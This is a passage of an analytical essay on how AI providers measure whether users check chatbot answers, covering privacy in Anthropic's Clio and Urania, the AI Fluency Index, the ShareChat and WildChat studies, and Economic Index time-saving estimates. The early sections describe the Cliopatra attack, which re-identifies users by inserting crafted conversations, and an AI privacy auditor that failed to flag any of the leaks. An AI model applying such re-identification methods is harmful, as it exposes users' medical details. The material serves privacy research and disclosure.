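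The attack also gets weaker as the data grow. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it produced a confident answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's main usage analysis in the Clio paper covered a million conversations, a scale that Annamalai and colleagues did not test. An attack like this probably poses little danger to a random Claude user. The danger is greater for someone an attacker has a reason to target and already knows something about.

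The results for the auditing model are worse. Across the four model families in the experiment, the attacker recovered the disease from 163 cluster descriptions. The auditor, which scored 98% on another kind of leak, flagged none of these descriptions and gave more than half of them the top privacy score. Its reasons included the lack of names and the fact that age and gender are common information. Each detail was harmless alone, but together they pointed to one person.

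Annamalai and colleagues tried each family's own model as the auditor and then Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither caught anything. Validating one model's labels with another's may therefore be unreliable, because models from different families may well apply the same criteria for what counts as a problem.

Before the attack had any effect, the small Claude model's summaries of the target chats already included the disease in 49% of cases and the age in 22%, although the model had been told to omit identifying information. Whether that is a failure depends on what counts as private information. Clio's prompt lists names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses "and so on", while Annamalai and colleagues argue that the Clio paper promises much broader protection.

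### Anthropic's response and the outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. By their account, the company replied promptly and questioned how feasible the attack was, but accepted that such attacks pose a risk. It was exploring better filters at both summary stages and tighter limits on who can use Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies on Claude usage data. It published cluster descriptions from the pilot. It also had a third party audit the system's privacy, and reported that the auditors were "unable to reidentify any users or find any violation of our threat model".

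Annamalai and colleagues object to the audit's threat model, which is the list of attackers and abilities that a system is meant to withstand. They say the audit did not consider outsiders who learn what a study will look at and add conversations designed to expose someone. The pilot makes such attackers more likely, since a researcher, or an acquaintance of one, would know the study's design. Annamalai and colleagues think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, and they point out that malicious users already run automated accounts at scale.

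Both sides could be right, since the auditors may have found no weakness under their assumptions while the attack works under different ones. A test of the current system at full size, with an attacker who can add conversations, would settle more than either result does. Kairouz works at Google, which competes with Anthropic, and co-authored Urania, an alternative to Clio. That is a reason to want somebody else to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't affect the measurements themselves.

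Summaries that quote users' conversations can leak private information even without an attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations, then clustered the conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in 50 of the 52 summaries that could have contained them. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleting text that looked like an identifier together eliminated the leaks, but also reduced the number of published clusters by 41%.

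The zero is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems, because the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings. The experiment also counted only exact copies, so it would have missed a paraphrase that identified someone. Mehta did not test Clio, whose descriptions are not meant to quote anyone. Counts and averages can't leak a user's words, so a provider could help measure checking by publishing the share of conversations with a dispute, without describing them.

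OpenAI's system is closer to this. As Annamalai and colleagues describe it, a filter removes personal details, five classifiers assign labels from fixed lists, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed labels leave fewer ways for private information to leak than free text does. Annamalai and colleagues still think the design is vulnerable in principle, because rare combinations of labels could identify a conversation, but they have not tested an attack on it.

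### Urania's formal guarantee

Urania replaces Clio's precautions with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Take any set of conversations and add or remove one. The guarantee limits how much this can change the probability of any published result:

Pr[result with the conversation] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result without it] + δ

The same limit holds with the two sides swapped. δ is a small allowance for failure, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When δ is zero and ε is 0.04, one person's conversation can change the probability of any result by at most about 4%. An attacker who reads the results learns almost nothing about whether that conversation was in the data, whatever else they know.

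*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gets this guarantee by adding random noise at each point where the conversations affect the output. Like Clio, it starts with embeddings, but it places the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the cluster's summary from the top keywords, without access to the conversations or summaries of them, so the guarantee does not depend on a model following instructions to leave out private details.

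Urania's privacy protection makes its summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared them with summaries from a simplified Clio they had built, and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also captured. The second column below adds up the three parts of ε in their privacy theorem, and leaves out the part used to choose the keyword list.

| Their name for the setting | Total ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Topic coverage |
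|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | no limit | no limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 16 | about 8.9 million | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 13 | about 440,000 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 7 | about 1,100 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 4 | about 55 | 0.078 |

At its strictest privacy setting, Urania missed more than nine topics in ten. Even that setting's formal privacy limit is loose, because it allows one conversation to make some result 55 times as likely. Urania produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest private setting and 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues suspect that certain kinds of conversation disappear first, but their tests can't show which. A better keyword list recovered some of the lost coverage, raising it from 0.461 to 0.589 at the low-privacy setting.

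Urania did better on other measures. An AI judge preferred its summaries to those of the simplified Clio in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because using a few common keywords makes a summary more focused. But both systems scored poorly when a judge rated their summaries separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

The noise helped against Cliopatra. With ε at 25, which is very weak protection, the share of the attacker's confident answers that were right fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model family. With ε at 50, the attacker was again right every time against a system running on Qwen. Urania protects individual conversations rather than people, so someone who discusses the same illness in thirty chats gets less protection than the formula implies.

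Privacy protection degrades simple rates much less than topic descriptions. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania to study image requests and kept the total ε at or below 0.04. They could still report 21 yes/no features for each group of conversations, including whether the user asked for a small change or started again with nearly the same prompt. However, the noise ruled out precise comparisons of word counts and similar measures.

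The standard noise added to a single count at ε = 0.04 is typically about 35 conversations. In a total of 2.1 million conversations, that is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but it would make the count for a cluster of 50 unreliable. A provider could therefore publish one overall rate of visible scrutiny with a strong privacy guarantee and almost no loss of accuracy. Labeling errors, which came to nearly four percentage points in the invented example, would matter far more, and differential privacy does not remove them.

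Breaking the rate down by topic is harder. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five systems with formal guarantees, notes that earlier work mostly releases each attribute separately. A reader might then learn how many conversations are about contracts and how many contain a dispute, but not how often people dispute answers about contracts.

### Rechecking a published figure

Clio's privacy rules prevent outsiders who doubt a published rate from reading a few thousand of the transcripts and labeling them again. Outsiders also can't apply a stricter definition of a dispute, try a different model or find out which conversations produced a surprising cluster.

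Outside researchers can rebuild parts of Clio. Annamalai and colleagues made their copy with help from the published prompts. But Clio's code was not public when Liu and colleagues wanted a comparison for Urania, so they wrote a simplified version. Anthropic also withholds the number of clusters it uses, because people running coordinated abuse could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice. A rebuilt system could run on a public collection such as WildChat, but its error rates there might not carry over to Claude's conversations. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat's users ask for quite different things from Claude's users, and that many of their prompts are for the image generator Midjourney.

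Stronger privacy makes rechecking even harder. To score Urania's summaries, Liu and colleagues needed a record of which conversation belonged to which summary, and releasing that record would break the privacy guarantee. They could score the summaries because they used a public dataset.

The provider is better placed than outsiders to check the model's labels. Anthropic's staff read 200 real conversations to validate Clio's summaries, under a policy that allows a few employees to see transcripts for limited purposes. They could check a label such as "user disputed the answer" in the same way, by hand-labeling a larger sample. For each language and product, they could then publish four counts: flagged conversations with and without a dispute, and unflagged conversations with and without one. These counts would contain nobody's words and would let outsiders correct the headline rate themselves,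 though outsiders would still have to trust the hand labels.

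## Studies that look for checking inside the conversation

Two studies from 2026 counted how often users visibly scrutinise what a model tells them. Anthropic ran one on its own logs. Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin of the University of Pittsburgh ran the other on ShareChat and WildChat, the two public collections. Both studies used an AI model for the labelling, and neither includes the four counts outsiders would need to correct its rates.

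### Anthropic's AI Fluency Index

Anthropic (2026) released the AI Fluency Index in February to measure how skilfully people work with Claude. It starts from a list of 24 behaviours that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with the company. Anthropic can observe only 11 of them. The other 13 include being honest about AI's role in a piece of work and thinking about the consequences of sharing its output. Anthropic considers some of these 13 to be among the most consequential.

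The sample was 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026. Screening removed greetings, test messages and small talk, and kept conversations with several exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4 then answered 11 yes-or-no questions about each conversation. A yes covers the whole conversation, so a user who disputed one claim counts the same as a user who disputed ten.

Three of the behaviours involve evaluating Claude's output. All three were less common in conversations where Claude made an artifact:

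| Behaviour | All | No artifact | Artifact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies when Claude might be missing context | 20.3% | 21.0% | 15.8% | −5.2 points |
| Questions reasoning that doesn't hold up | 15.8% | 16.2% | 13.0% | −3.1 points |
| Checks facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 9.2% | 5.5% | −3.7 points |

(The middle difference reflects rounding.) Artifacts here are code, documents, interactive tools and other outputs, and 12.3% of the conversations had one. Anthropic's spring report used a much broader definition and found artifacts in 93% of conversations.

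People who made artifacts also gave Claude more direction. They clarified their goal in 64% of conversations, compared with 49% of other conversations, and specified a format in 43%, compared with 28%.

The three gaps are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The fact-checking gap has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, if we treat the conversations as independent. But the 5.5% represents only about 66 conversations. If the classifier had missed 45 fact checks in artifact conversations and none elsewhere, the fact-checking gap would disappear.

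### Three explanations for the artifact gap

Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished. Alternatively, artifact tasks may depend less on factual precision, as when someone designs a user interface. Or users may evaluate artifacts where Anthropic can't see, by running the code, testing the app or showing the draft to a colleague.

The first explanation became the popular one, but nobody measured how polished the outputs were. The classifiers recorded whether a conversation had an artifact, so they counted a rough script but not a polished explanation in the chat window.

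The sizes of the two declines give the second explanation some support. Fact-checking was 40% less common with an artifact, while questioning Claude's reasoning was only 19% less common, which is roughly what we'd expect if artifact tasks involve fewer facts. However, *WildClaims* (2025) gives examples of people using ChatGPT to edit a profile, draft legal text and write fiction. All the examples contain factual claims that need checking, and one depends on historical practices in feudal Japan. So this explanation probably works better for interfaces than for documents.

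Outside checks are plausible too, because people seem to prefer them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveyed how people check a chatbot and found that the most common ways were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and checking what other internet users had said. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common. If outside checks account for the gap, people may check artifacts at least as often as anything else.

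Anthropic could learn more by reporting the gap separately for code and for documents. Users can run code, so if outside checks explain the gap, it should be bigger for code. If documents full of factual claims had the same gap, the idea that facts matter less would be less plausible.

The press coverage was less careful. The technology site The Decoder claimed in a headline that polished output "makes users less likely to check for errors", although the article lists all three explanations. ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026) presents a difference as a rate. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 13% of artifact conversations, which was 3.1 percentage points lower than in other conversations. The title also refers to a share of users, but the study measured shares of conversations.

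Anthropic's wording can suggest that artifacts cause people to check less. The company writes that people are less likely to question Claude's reasoning "when AI produces artifacts", and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* calls the pattern "the artifact effect", though it notes that the data are not causal. Nobody compared the same person doing the same task with and without an artifact. The comparison shows only that users visibly evaluated Claude's work less often in conversations with artifacts than in those without, as far as the classifiers can be trusted.

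### Long conversations and untested classifiers

A longer conversation gives a user more chances to show any behaviour. If a user has a 2% chance of questioning Claude's reasoning in each message, the chance that they do so at least once is about 10% over five messages and about 33% over twenty.

One of the strongest patterns Anthropic reports is that users question Claude's reasoning more often in conversations where they "iterate", meaning that they build on earlier exchanges instead of taking the first answer and moving on. Users iterated in 85.7% of conversations. They questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of those conversations and in 3.2% of the rest. Anthropic concludes that people should stay in the conversation. But conversations with iteration are presumably longer, which gives users more chances to question an answer. The two behaviours also overlap, since disputing an answer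 is one way of building on it. Anthropic doesn't report rates per message or by conversation length, so we can't tell how much of the difference would remain after accounting for length.

The artifact gap is harder to dismiss as an effect of iteration. Users iterated in 94% of conversations with artifacts and 85% of those without. If iteration were all that mattered, they would have questioned Claude's reasoning about 1.4 percentage points more often when there was an artifact. They questioned it 3.1 points less often, so adjusting for iteration would widen the gap to about 4.5 points.

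The bigger problem is that Anthropic reports no precision, recall or agreement with human readers for any of the 11 classifiers. It reports two other checks:

- The rates were stable. Most varied by one to five points from day to day, and by three points or fewer across six languages.
- Staff read 200 of the chats that the screening step had removed and found that none qualified for any of the behaviours.

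Neither check shows that the labels are right. A classifier that makes the same mistakes every day will produce stable rates, and the classifiers did not label the 200 chats. The hypothetical classifier in the previous section turned a true rate of 5% into a reported 8.75%, almost exactly the Index's figure for fact-checking. The Index would be most useful as a baseline, if Anthropic repeats it with the same classifiers or runs the old and new ones side by side.

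### Who is in ShareChat and WildChat

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected the 142,808 conversations in *SHARECHAT* from links that people had made public. They found the links through the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. ChatGPT accounts for over 70% of the conversations and Claude for less than 1%. Biswas and Lin used English conversations from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They left Claude out because its export format didn't suit their analysis.

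People choose which chats to share. Yan and colleagues think people probably favour conversations they find appropriate or valuable. Some may share a chat because they caught the model making an embarrassing mistake, which would add disputes to the data.

WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. They knew strangers might read what they wrote, which may have changed how they behaved. Biswas and Lin used only English conversations from the United States, up to July 2025. Neither collection is a sample of people at work, and the consulting analyst with a confidential market summary probably wouldn't appear in either.

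### How often users question an answer

Biswas and Lin's unit is an answer together with the user's next message. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, gave each pair one of four labels:

- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence, grounds or confirmation, without offering a different answer.
- **Challenging:** the user says the answer is wrong, or proposes a correction or alternative.
- **Accepting:** the user carries on without doing either.
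- **Not qualifying:** the answer contains no checkable claim or recommendation, the reply doesn't engage with it, or the reply is too ambiguous to label.

A reply that both asks for a source and offers a correction counts as a challenge. Of the 489,283 pairs, 368,644 qualified, and users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of those. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. Two-thirds of the qualifying pairs come from ShareChat, so the combined figure depends heavily on people who share their chats.

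The other 71.3% count as accepting, including any users who checked the answer outside the chat.

Biswas and Lin don't give an overall split between checking and challenging. They do report what users did next after each type of reply:

| Previous reply | Next reply checks | Next reply challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| Checking | 21.9% | 17.4% |
| Challenging | 10.4% | 34.6% |
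| Not qualifying | 6.5% | 9.4% |

If these rates held throughout a long conversation, about 9% of all replies would be checks and 14% would be challenges, which are the better evidence of checking outside the conversation. These figures are only a rough guide to the whole sample, because the table leaves out conversations with a single scored reply.

In the table, users were also 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but most of that gap comes from differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, the gap was close to zero among conversations with at least five qualifying replies, and three to four points in longer ones. So in some conversations users question answers throughout, and questioning one answer does little to prompt them to question the next.

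### Which answers and tasks attract scrutiny

Biswas and Lin also looked for features of an answer that are associated with scrutiny. In the table below, a ratio of 1.5 under checking would mean that checking was 1.5 times as likely, relative to accepting, when the answer had that feature. The ratios are adjusted for topic, answer length, model and position in the conversation.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
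|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Invokes research, reports or experts | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggests that the user verify it | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Contains a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Declines part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

(The ratios for web addresses allow for the platform but not for the exact model version.)

Features associated with checking also tend to be associated with challenging. Only uncertainty clearly favoured one over the other, and it favoured checking by just 6%.

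The figure for web addresses is surprising because, in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. But the links in these answers were not randomly assigned. A chatbot may add links when a subject is contested, or because a sceptical user has already asked for them. The exports are also incomplete and may be missing links that some users saw on screen. Biswas and Lin found a web address in 1.33% of answers, while 31.9% invoked research, reports or some other authority.

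None of these features helps much to predict what a user will do. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model that used only the answer's features scored 0.55. One that used the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59, and one that used all of these features scored 0.62.

To compare tasks, Biswas and Lin took conversations with at least five qualifying replies and picked out the most sceptical tenth, in which users questioned at least 70.6% of the answers. These made up 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, and 5.2% of those that began with writing. Users tend to come back with failing code, whereas someone who spots a clumsy or false sentence can fix it in the document, so the lower share for writing doesn't show that writers are credulous.

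What counts as scrutiny also varies by task. When people were looking for information, they were nearly three times as likely as usual to challenge a partial refusal (a ratio of 2.93). Many may have been complaining about the refusal rather than disputing a fact. In technical help, users checked hedged answers slightly more often than usual (1.08) and challenged them less often (0.86).

### What one coder's audit can tell us

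To test the model's labels, one person coded 200 replies labeled as checking and 200 labeled as challenging, without seeing the labels. The coder agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. No second person coded the same replies, so we don't know whether another reader would distinguish the categories in the same way.

Biswas and Lin say that recall is unknown because they audited each label separately and did not build a full table of errors. But the audit limits how low recall could be. The coder agreed with only 81% of the accepting labels, which implies that around 50,000 of them are wrong across the whole sample. If every one of those replies was really a check or a challenge, the scrutiny rate would be about 40%, and the model would have found only three-fifths to two-thirds of the true cases. If none of them should have qualified, the rate would be about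 30%. Publishing the coder's preferred labels would narrow this range with no extra work.

### Why the two studies' rates don't compare

The 28.7% figure and the Index's 8.7% for fact-checking measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Claude's users are three times as careless.

Biswas and Lin count replies, while Anthropic counts conversations. If users questioned 28.7% of answers at random, 82% of conversations with five checkable answers would contain at least one questioned answer. Real scrutiny clusters in certain conversations, so the true share would be lower, but counting by conversation should still raise the Index's rates. They are lower than Biswas and Lin's anyway, so the studies must differ a lot in some other way.

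The rates may differ because the studies define scrutiny differently. Anthropic splits evaluation into three behaviours and doesn't report how many conversations had at least one of them. That share must be between 20.3%, if the other two occurred only in conversations where users also pointed out missing context, and 44.8%, if the three never overlapped. Pointing out missing context may not count as scrutiny in Biswas and Lin's sense, since a user who adds a forgotten detail isn't disputing anything. The denominators also differ. Biswas and Lin drop replies that don't qualify, and their rate would fall to 21.6% if they kept them. Anthropic keeps every conversation that passes its screening, including those with nothing to check.

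The people and the models also differ. Anthropic sampled one week of Claude use in 2026, while the public collections go back to 2023 and consist mostly of ChatGPT conversations. Within WildChat, the scrutiny rate ranged from 20.1% for one version of GPT-3.5 to 34.8% for one version of GPT-4o. Because the rate varies this much between models in the same collection, a difference between two companies' products is very hard to interpret.

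Biswas and Lin found that users in these collections visibly questioned more than a quarter of the checkable answers they replied to. This is evidence against the idea that people simply accept whatever a chatbot tells them, but it doesn't show how many of those questions were real checks.

### Whether users object to the answers that are wrong

Visible scrutiny would be more informative if it tracked errors. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took WildChat conversations in which a user had stated a position and ChatGPT had clearly contradicted or endorsed it. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a contradiction and 8.2% after an endorsement. Whether ChatGPT was right made less difference:

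| ChatGPT's response | Pushback when judged correct | Pushback when judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

On these figures, users were less likely to object when ChatGPT endorsed their mistake than when it correctly contradicted them. However, an AI model judged what was correct. When a second model judged a smaller set of contradictions, users had pushed back on 14% of the correct ones and 27% of the incorrect ones, so the link between pushback and accuracy could be stronger than it appears in the table.

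Huang also gives a rare figure for recall. On a separate public dataset of disagreements, the AI judge that labelled pushback detected only about 45% of them. This judge is different from the model that Biswas and Lin used, and the dataset covers conversations about recommendations, but the result suggests that a classifier can be quite precise and still miss most of the cases it is meant to detect.

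Smaller studies of students come closer to showing what people do with an answer. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) sorts students' ChatGPT conversations into five genres. The rarest, trust calibration and verification, appeared among only 7 of 36 students. One of the other students asked where to find a book, was told to try bookshops or libraries, asked an unrelated question and let the session lapse. The student may have been satisfied or given up. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), students annotated their own chat logs, marking what they had copied, what they had used only to learn from and whether they had checked it by other means. This method depends on the students' memory and honesty, but it can reveal checks made outside the chat, which no classifier could find in the text.

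*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found failures in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Much of this is because 63% of the conversations contain only one user message, so the user never replied to an answer. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign from the user fell to 50%.

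Two AI models agreed on 94% of the failure labels, but both worked from the same short report of signals in each conversation. When they read the transcripts instead, agreement fell to 86%. Potts and Sudhof read sample conversations themselves to develop the categories, but they don't report how often people agreed with the final labels. Their most common type of invisible failure is "the walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly without explanation, possibly to look for a better answer elsewhere.

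## Success and time saved as judged from transcripts, and experiments that measured the work itself

A user who never questions an answer may still get good work from it and save time. Anthropic has tried to measure this by having Claude read transcripts and judge how far users delegated their tasks, how much time they saved and whether the work succeeded. It has used these judgments to estimate how much AI could add to American productivity. But whether a task succeeded and how long it took depend partly on what the user did after leaving the chat. Researchers have followed people through that later work in a few experiments. In one, people felt they were working faster when they were working more slowly. In another, heavy use of AI models brought no clear gain on the main outcome.

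### How the Economic Index labels delegation

The Economic Index sorts conversations into five interaction patterns. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, introduced them with an example of each:

| Pattern | Counts as | Example | Evidence that the user checked Claude's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | User asks Claude to format a document | None |
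| Feedback loop | Automation | User reports an error from a script, then a different error | The user ran the code |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | User likes a draft marketing strategy but wants concrete metrics | The user read at least part of the draft |
| Learning | Augmentation | User asks how neural networks work | None |
| Validation | Augmentation | User asks whether the logic of their own database query is right | None, because Claude is checking the user's work |

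Claude assigns each conversation to one pattern, or to none if nothing fits. The automation share is the share of conversations assigned to the directive or feedback loop patterns. Augmentation means Claude helps a person who stays involved.

The validation share counts conversations in which the model checks the person's work, so it does not measure how often people check AI output. Validation was the smallest of the five patterns in the first study, and nearly all of it concerned translation.

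None of the patterns is specific to checking Claude's work. A conversation counts as validation if the consulting analyst writes her market summary herself and asks Claude to find mistakes. If Claude writes the summary and she asks where the 14% came from, the conversation probably counts as task iteration, as it would if she had only asked for a friendlier tone.

The feedback loop category has the opposite problem. A user who pastes in an error message has run the code outside the chat, which is about the strongest evidence of checking that a transcript can contain. Yet the conversation counts as automation, which Handa and colleagues describe as work with "minimal human involvement". If a better model writes code that runs the first time, the conversation is classed as directive, which also counts as automation. The automation share stays the same, but the transcript no longer shows whether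 the user ran the code.

The boundary between automation and augmentation has also become less clear. In the first study, a feedback loop was work guided by something in the user's environment, such as an error message. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines it more loosely, as users automating a task and giving Claude feedback as needed. Anthropic's report on spring 2026 gives the example of someone who has an email edited and then asks for it to be more casual. That request counts as automation, but it is hard to distinguish from the original example of task iteration, asking for concrete metrics in a marketing strategy, which counts as augmentation.

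Handa and colleagues note that people may edit Claude's output outside the chat, so the true share of augmentation could be higher than the 57% they found. A high automation share doesn't mean users left much to Claude's judgment. Anthropic, which scores autonomy separately, points out that translating a paragraph is highly automated but involves few decisions.

### How much of the trend comes from the labelling model

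Human raters agreed that Claude had chosen the best pattern in 90.7% of 150 conversations. That is respectable, but all 150 came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that such conversations probably differ from ordinary ones. The sample is also too small to give a useful error rate for rare patterns.

In one case, a new labelling model changed a published trend. Anthropic reported that the automation share on Claude.ai rose from 42% in March 2025 to 49% in August, but in between it had switched its labelling model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with the older model, they got 45%, so four of the seven points came from the switch. The remaining rise seems real, and they found the shift towards directive conversations across many kinds of occupation.

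By November, the share had fallen four points from its August level, to 45%, but Anthropic had changed the labelling model again, to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says in a footnote that such changes tend to have modest effects, but a four-point effect would be modest relative to 45% and could still account for the whole fall.

Appel and colleagues suggest that users may have delegated more because the models improved, or because they learned which tasks they could hand over. Either could happen whether users checked the output more, less or as much as before.

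### Estimating the time saved

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai. For each one, Claude estimated how long the work would take a competent professional without AI and how long it took the user with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken an average of about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%.

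Anthropic warns that it can't account for time people spend on a task outside the conversation, including time spent checking Claude's work. Suppose the analyst's market summary would take her 90 minutes by hand, and she gets a draft after 18 minutes in the chat, a saving of 80%. If she then spends 30 minutes comparing the figures with the trade association's report, her total rises to 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%, but the transcript is the same as if she hadn't checked.

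In general:

saving = 1 − (time in the chat + time checking) ÷ time without AI

If checking took 72 minutes, she would save no time. She might also have checked a summary she wrote herself. If that would have taken ten minutes, and the 90 minutes don't include it, the fair comparison is between 48 minutes and 100, a saving of 52%.

The caveat is harder to interpret because Anthropic's prompt instructs Claude to consider the time users spent reviewing outputs, as well as time spent running code or carrying out suggestions outside the conversation, if directly relevant to the task. The 80% may therefore already allow for some checking, but the allowance is a guess. Claude is told to assume realistic typing and reading speeds and to give a single number of minutes, so nobody can separate out the time allowed for checking and replace it with a measurement.

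### What Anthropic validated

Anthropic tested the estimates in two ways. It reworded the prompt and ran the versions on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The estimates stayed similar, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

The other test compared Claude's estimates with real completion times. Anthropic took 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had recorded how long each one took, and gave Claude only the title and description of each. Claude's estimates ranked the tasks nearly as well as the developers' own estimates did. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

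Both tests concern how long a task takes without AI. Anthropic also estimated how long users spent with Claude, but it had no measured times to compare with that estimate. Any time spent checking the output would count toward this second figure, and some of the biggest savings depend heavily on it. Claude estimated that users completed certain curriculum-development tasks in 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours, a saving of about 96%. A teacher could easily spend an hour reading a new curriculum before using it, which would reduce the saving to 74%.

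Anthropic then used the estimates to calculate that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of US labour productivity over a decade, if the whole economy adopted them. Checking matters even more in this calculation, because it measures the gain on each task as a logarithm:

gain = ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

For the analyst, the gain is ln(90/18), or 1.61, if she doesn't check, and ln(90/48), or 0.63, if she does. Half an hour with the association's report removes 61% of it. If checking reduced the gain on every task by the same proportion, the 1.8 points would become 0.7. (The half hour is invented, so this shows how sensitive the estimate is and is not a correction to it.)

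### Claude's judgment of Claude's success

In January 2026, Anthropic added a measure of task success, which it describes as Claude's assessment of whether Claude completed the task. On Claude.ai, Claude judges the conversation. On the API, it judges a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, because Anthropic has no metadata linking one request to the next. Claude makes these judgments without using later reports from users or the finished work.

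To validate the Claude.ai version, Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts from users who had given feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. It found that answers to a simple question about success matched human ratings better than answers to a more elaborate one. The company aimed for what it calls directional accuracy, meaning that higher scores should go with more of what it wants to measure, and it cautions against treating the measures as exact.

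Agreement with the researcher is useful because it shows that Claude reads a transcript much as a person would. But even perfect agreement wouldn't show whether the finished work was good, because a person can't judge that from a transcript either. If Claude and the researcher both read the analyst's chat, they would probably both conclude that she got the summary she asked for, and neither would know that the 14% came from an earlier year's report.

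Claude judged that 67% of tasks on Claude.ai succeeded, compared with 49% on the API. Anthropic suggests that the rate is higher on Claude.ai because people in a chat can clarify what they want and correct Claude's course. That is plausible, but Claude also had different amounts of evidence when judging the two groups. An API response that correctly completes one step of a long job could look like a failure when Claude reads it alone.

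The success rate also varies by type of task. It was 61% for a group of software-development requests and 78% for a group about managing personal life. Software tasks are probably harder, but their failures are also easier to find in a transcript because users paste in error messages.

Users' choice of tasks also affects success rates. Anthropic compared its figures with those of METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In METR's fixed set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about two hours. The equivalent length was 3.5 hours in Anthropic's API data and about 19 hours on Claude.ai, though Anthropic extrapolated a line to get the Claude.ai figure.

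METR assigns the tasks, whereas Claude's users choose their own and can break a long job into smaller steps. If users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the observed success rate will overstate how well Claude would do on work in general. A better model might not raise the rate, because users might give it harder problems.

### Why a success rate is not an allowance for checking

Anthropic added success rates to its productivity estimate because critics had said the original ignored reliability. It acknowledges that the benefits will be smaller than the raw time savings if workers have to validate AI output. It multiplied the gain on each task by that task's success rate before adding up the results. The estimate fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 using Claude.ai data, and to 1.0 using API data.

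This is a sensible first step, but it accounts only for failure, not for the time that checking takes. With a success rate of two-thirds, the analyst's gain of 1.61 becomes 1.07, equivalent to finishing the summary in about 31 minutes. But she doesn't know in advance which third of her drafts will fail, so she has to check all of them.

Suppose she spends 18 minutes in the chat and 30 minutes checking each draft, and that her checks catch every failure. When a draft fails, she throws it away and writes the summary by hand in 90 minutes. Her average time is then 78 minutes (18 + 30 + a third of 90), and she saves 13%. Anthropic's adjustment implies a saving of 66%. Most people probably save somewhere between 13% and 66%, since a bad draft is often partly usable and much output takes less than half an hour to check.

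Anthropic defends its method in a footnote, arguing that scaling the gain by the success rate makes sense if a task consists of smaller parts and workers use AI only on the parts where it is effective. This assumes workers can tell where Claude will be effective before they use it. Experienced users may often be able to, but a transcript doesn't show how they learned to do so or how many bad drafts it took.

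In the same report, Anthropic also accounts for work that AI doesn't speed up and that holds back the rest of a job. Its example is a teacher who prepares lessons faster but spends just as long with students. In one version, this adjustment and the success rate together lowered the estimate to 0.8 points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. Reviewing could hold work back similarly. If a consulting firm's analysts produce twice as many summaries but a manager has to approve each one, the manager's reading time limits how many reach clients.

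### OpenAI's reading of the next message

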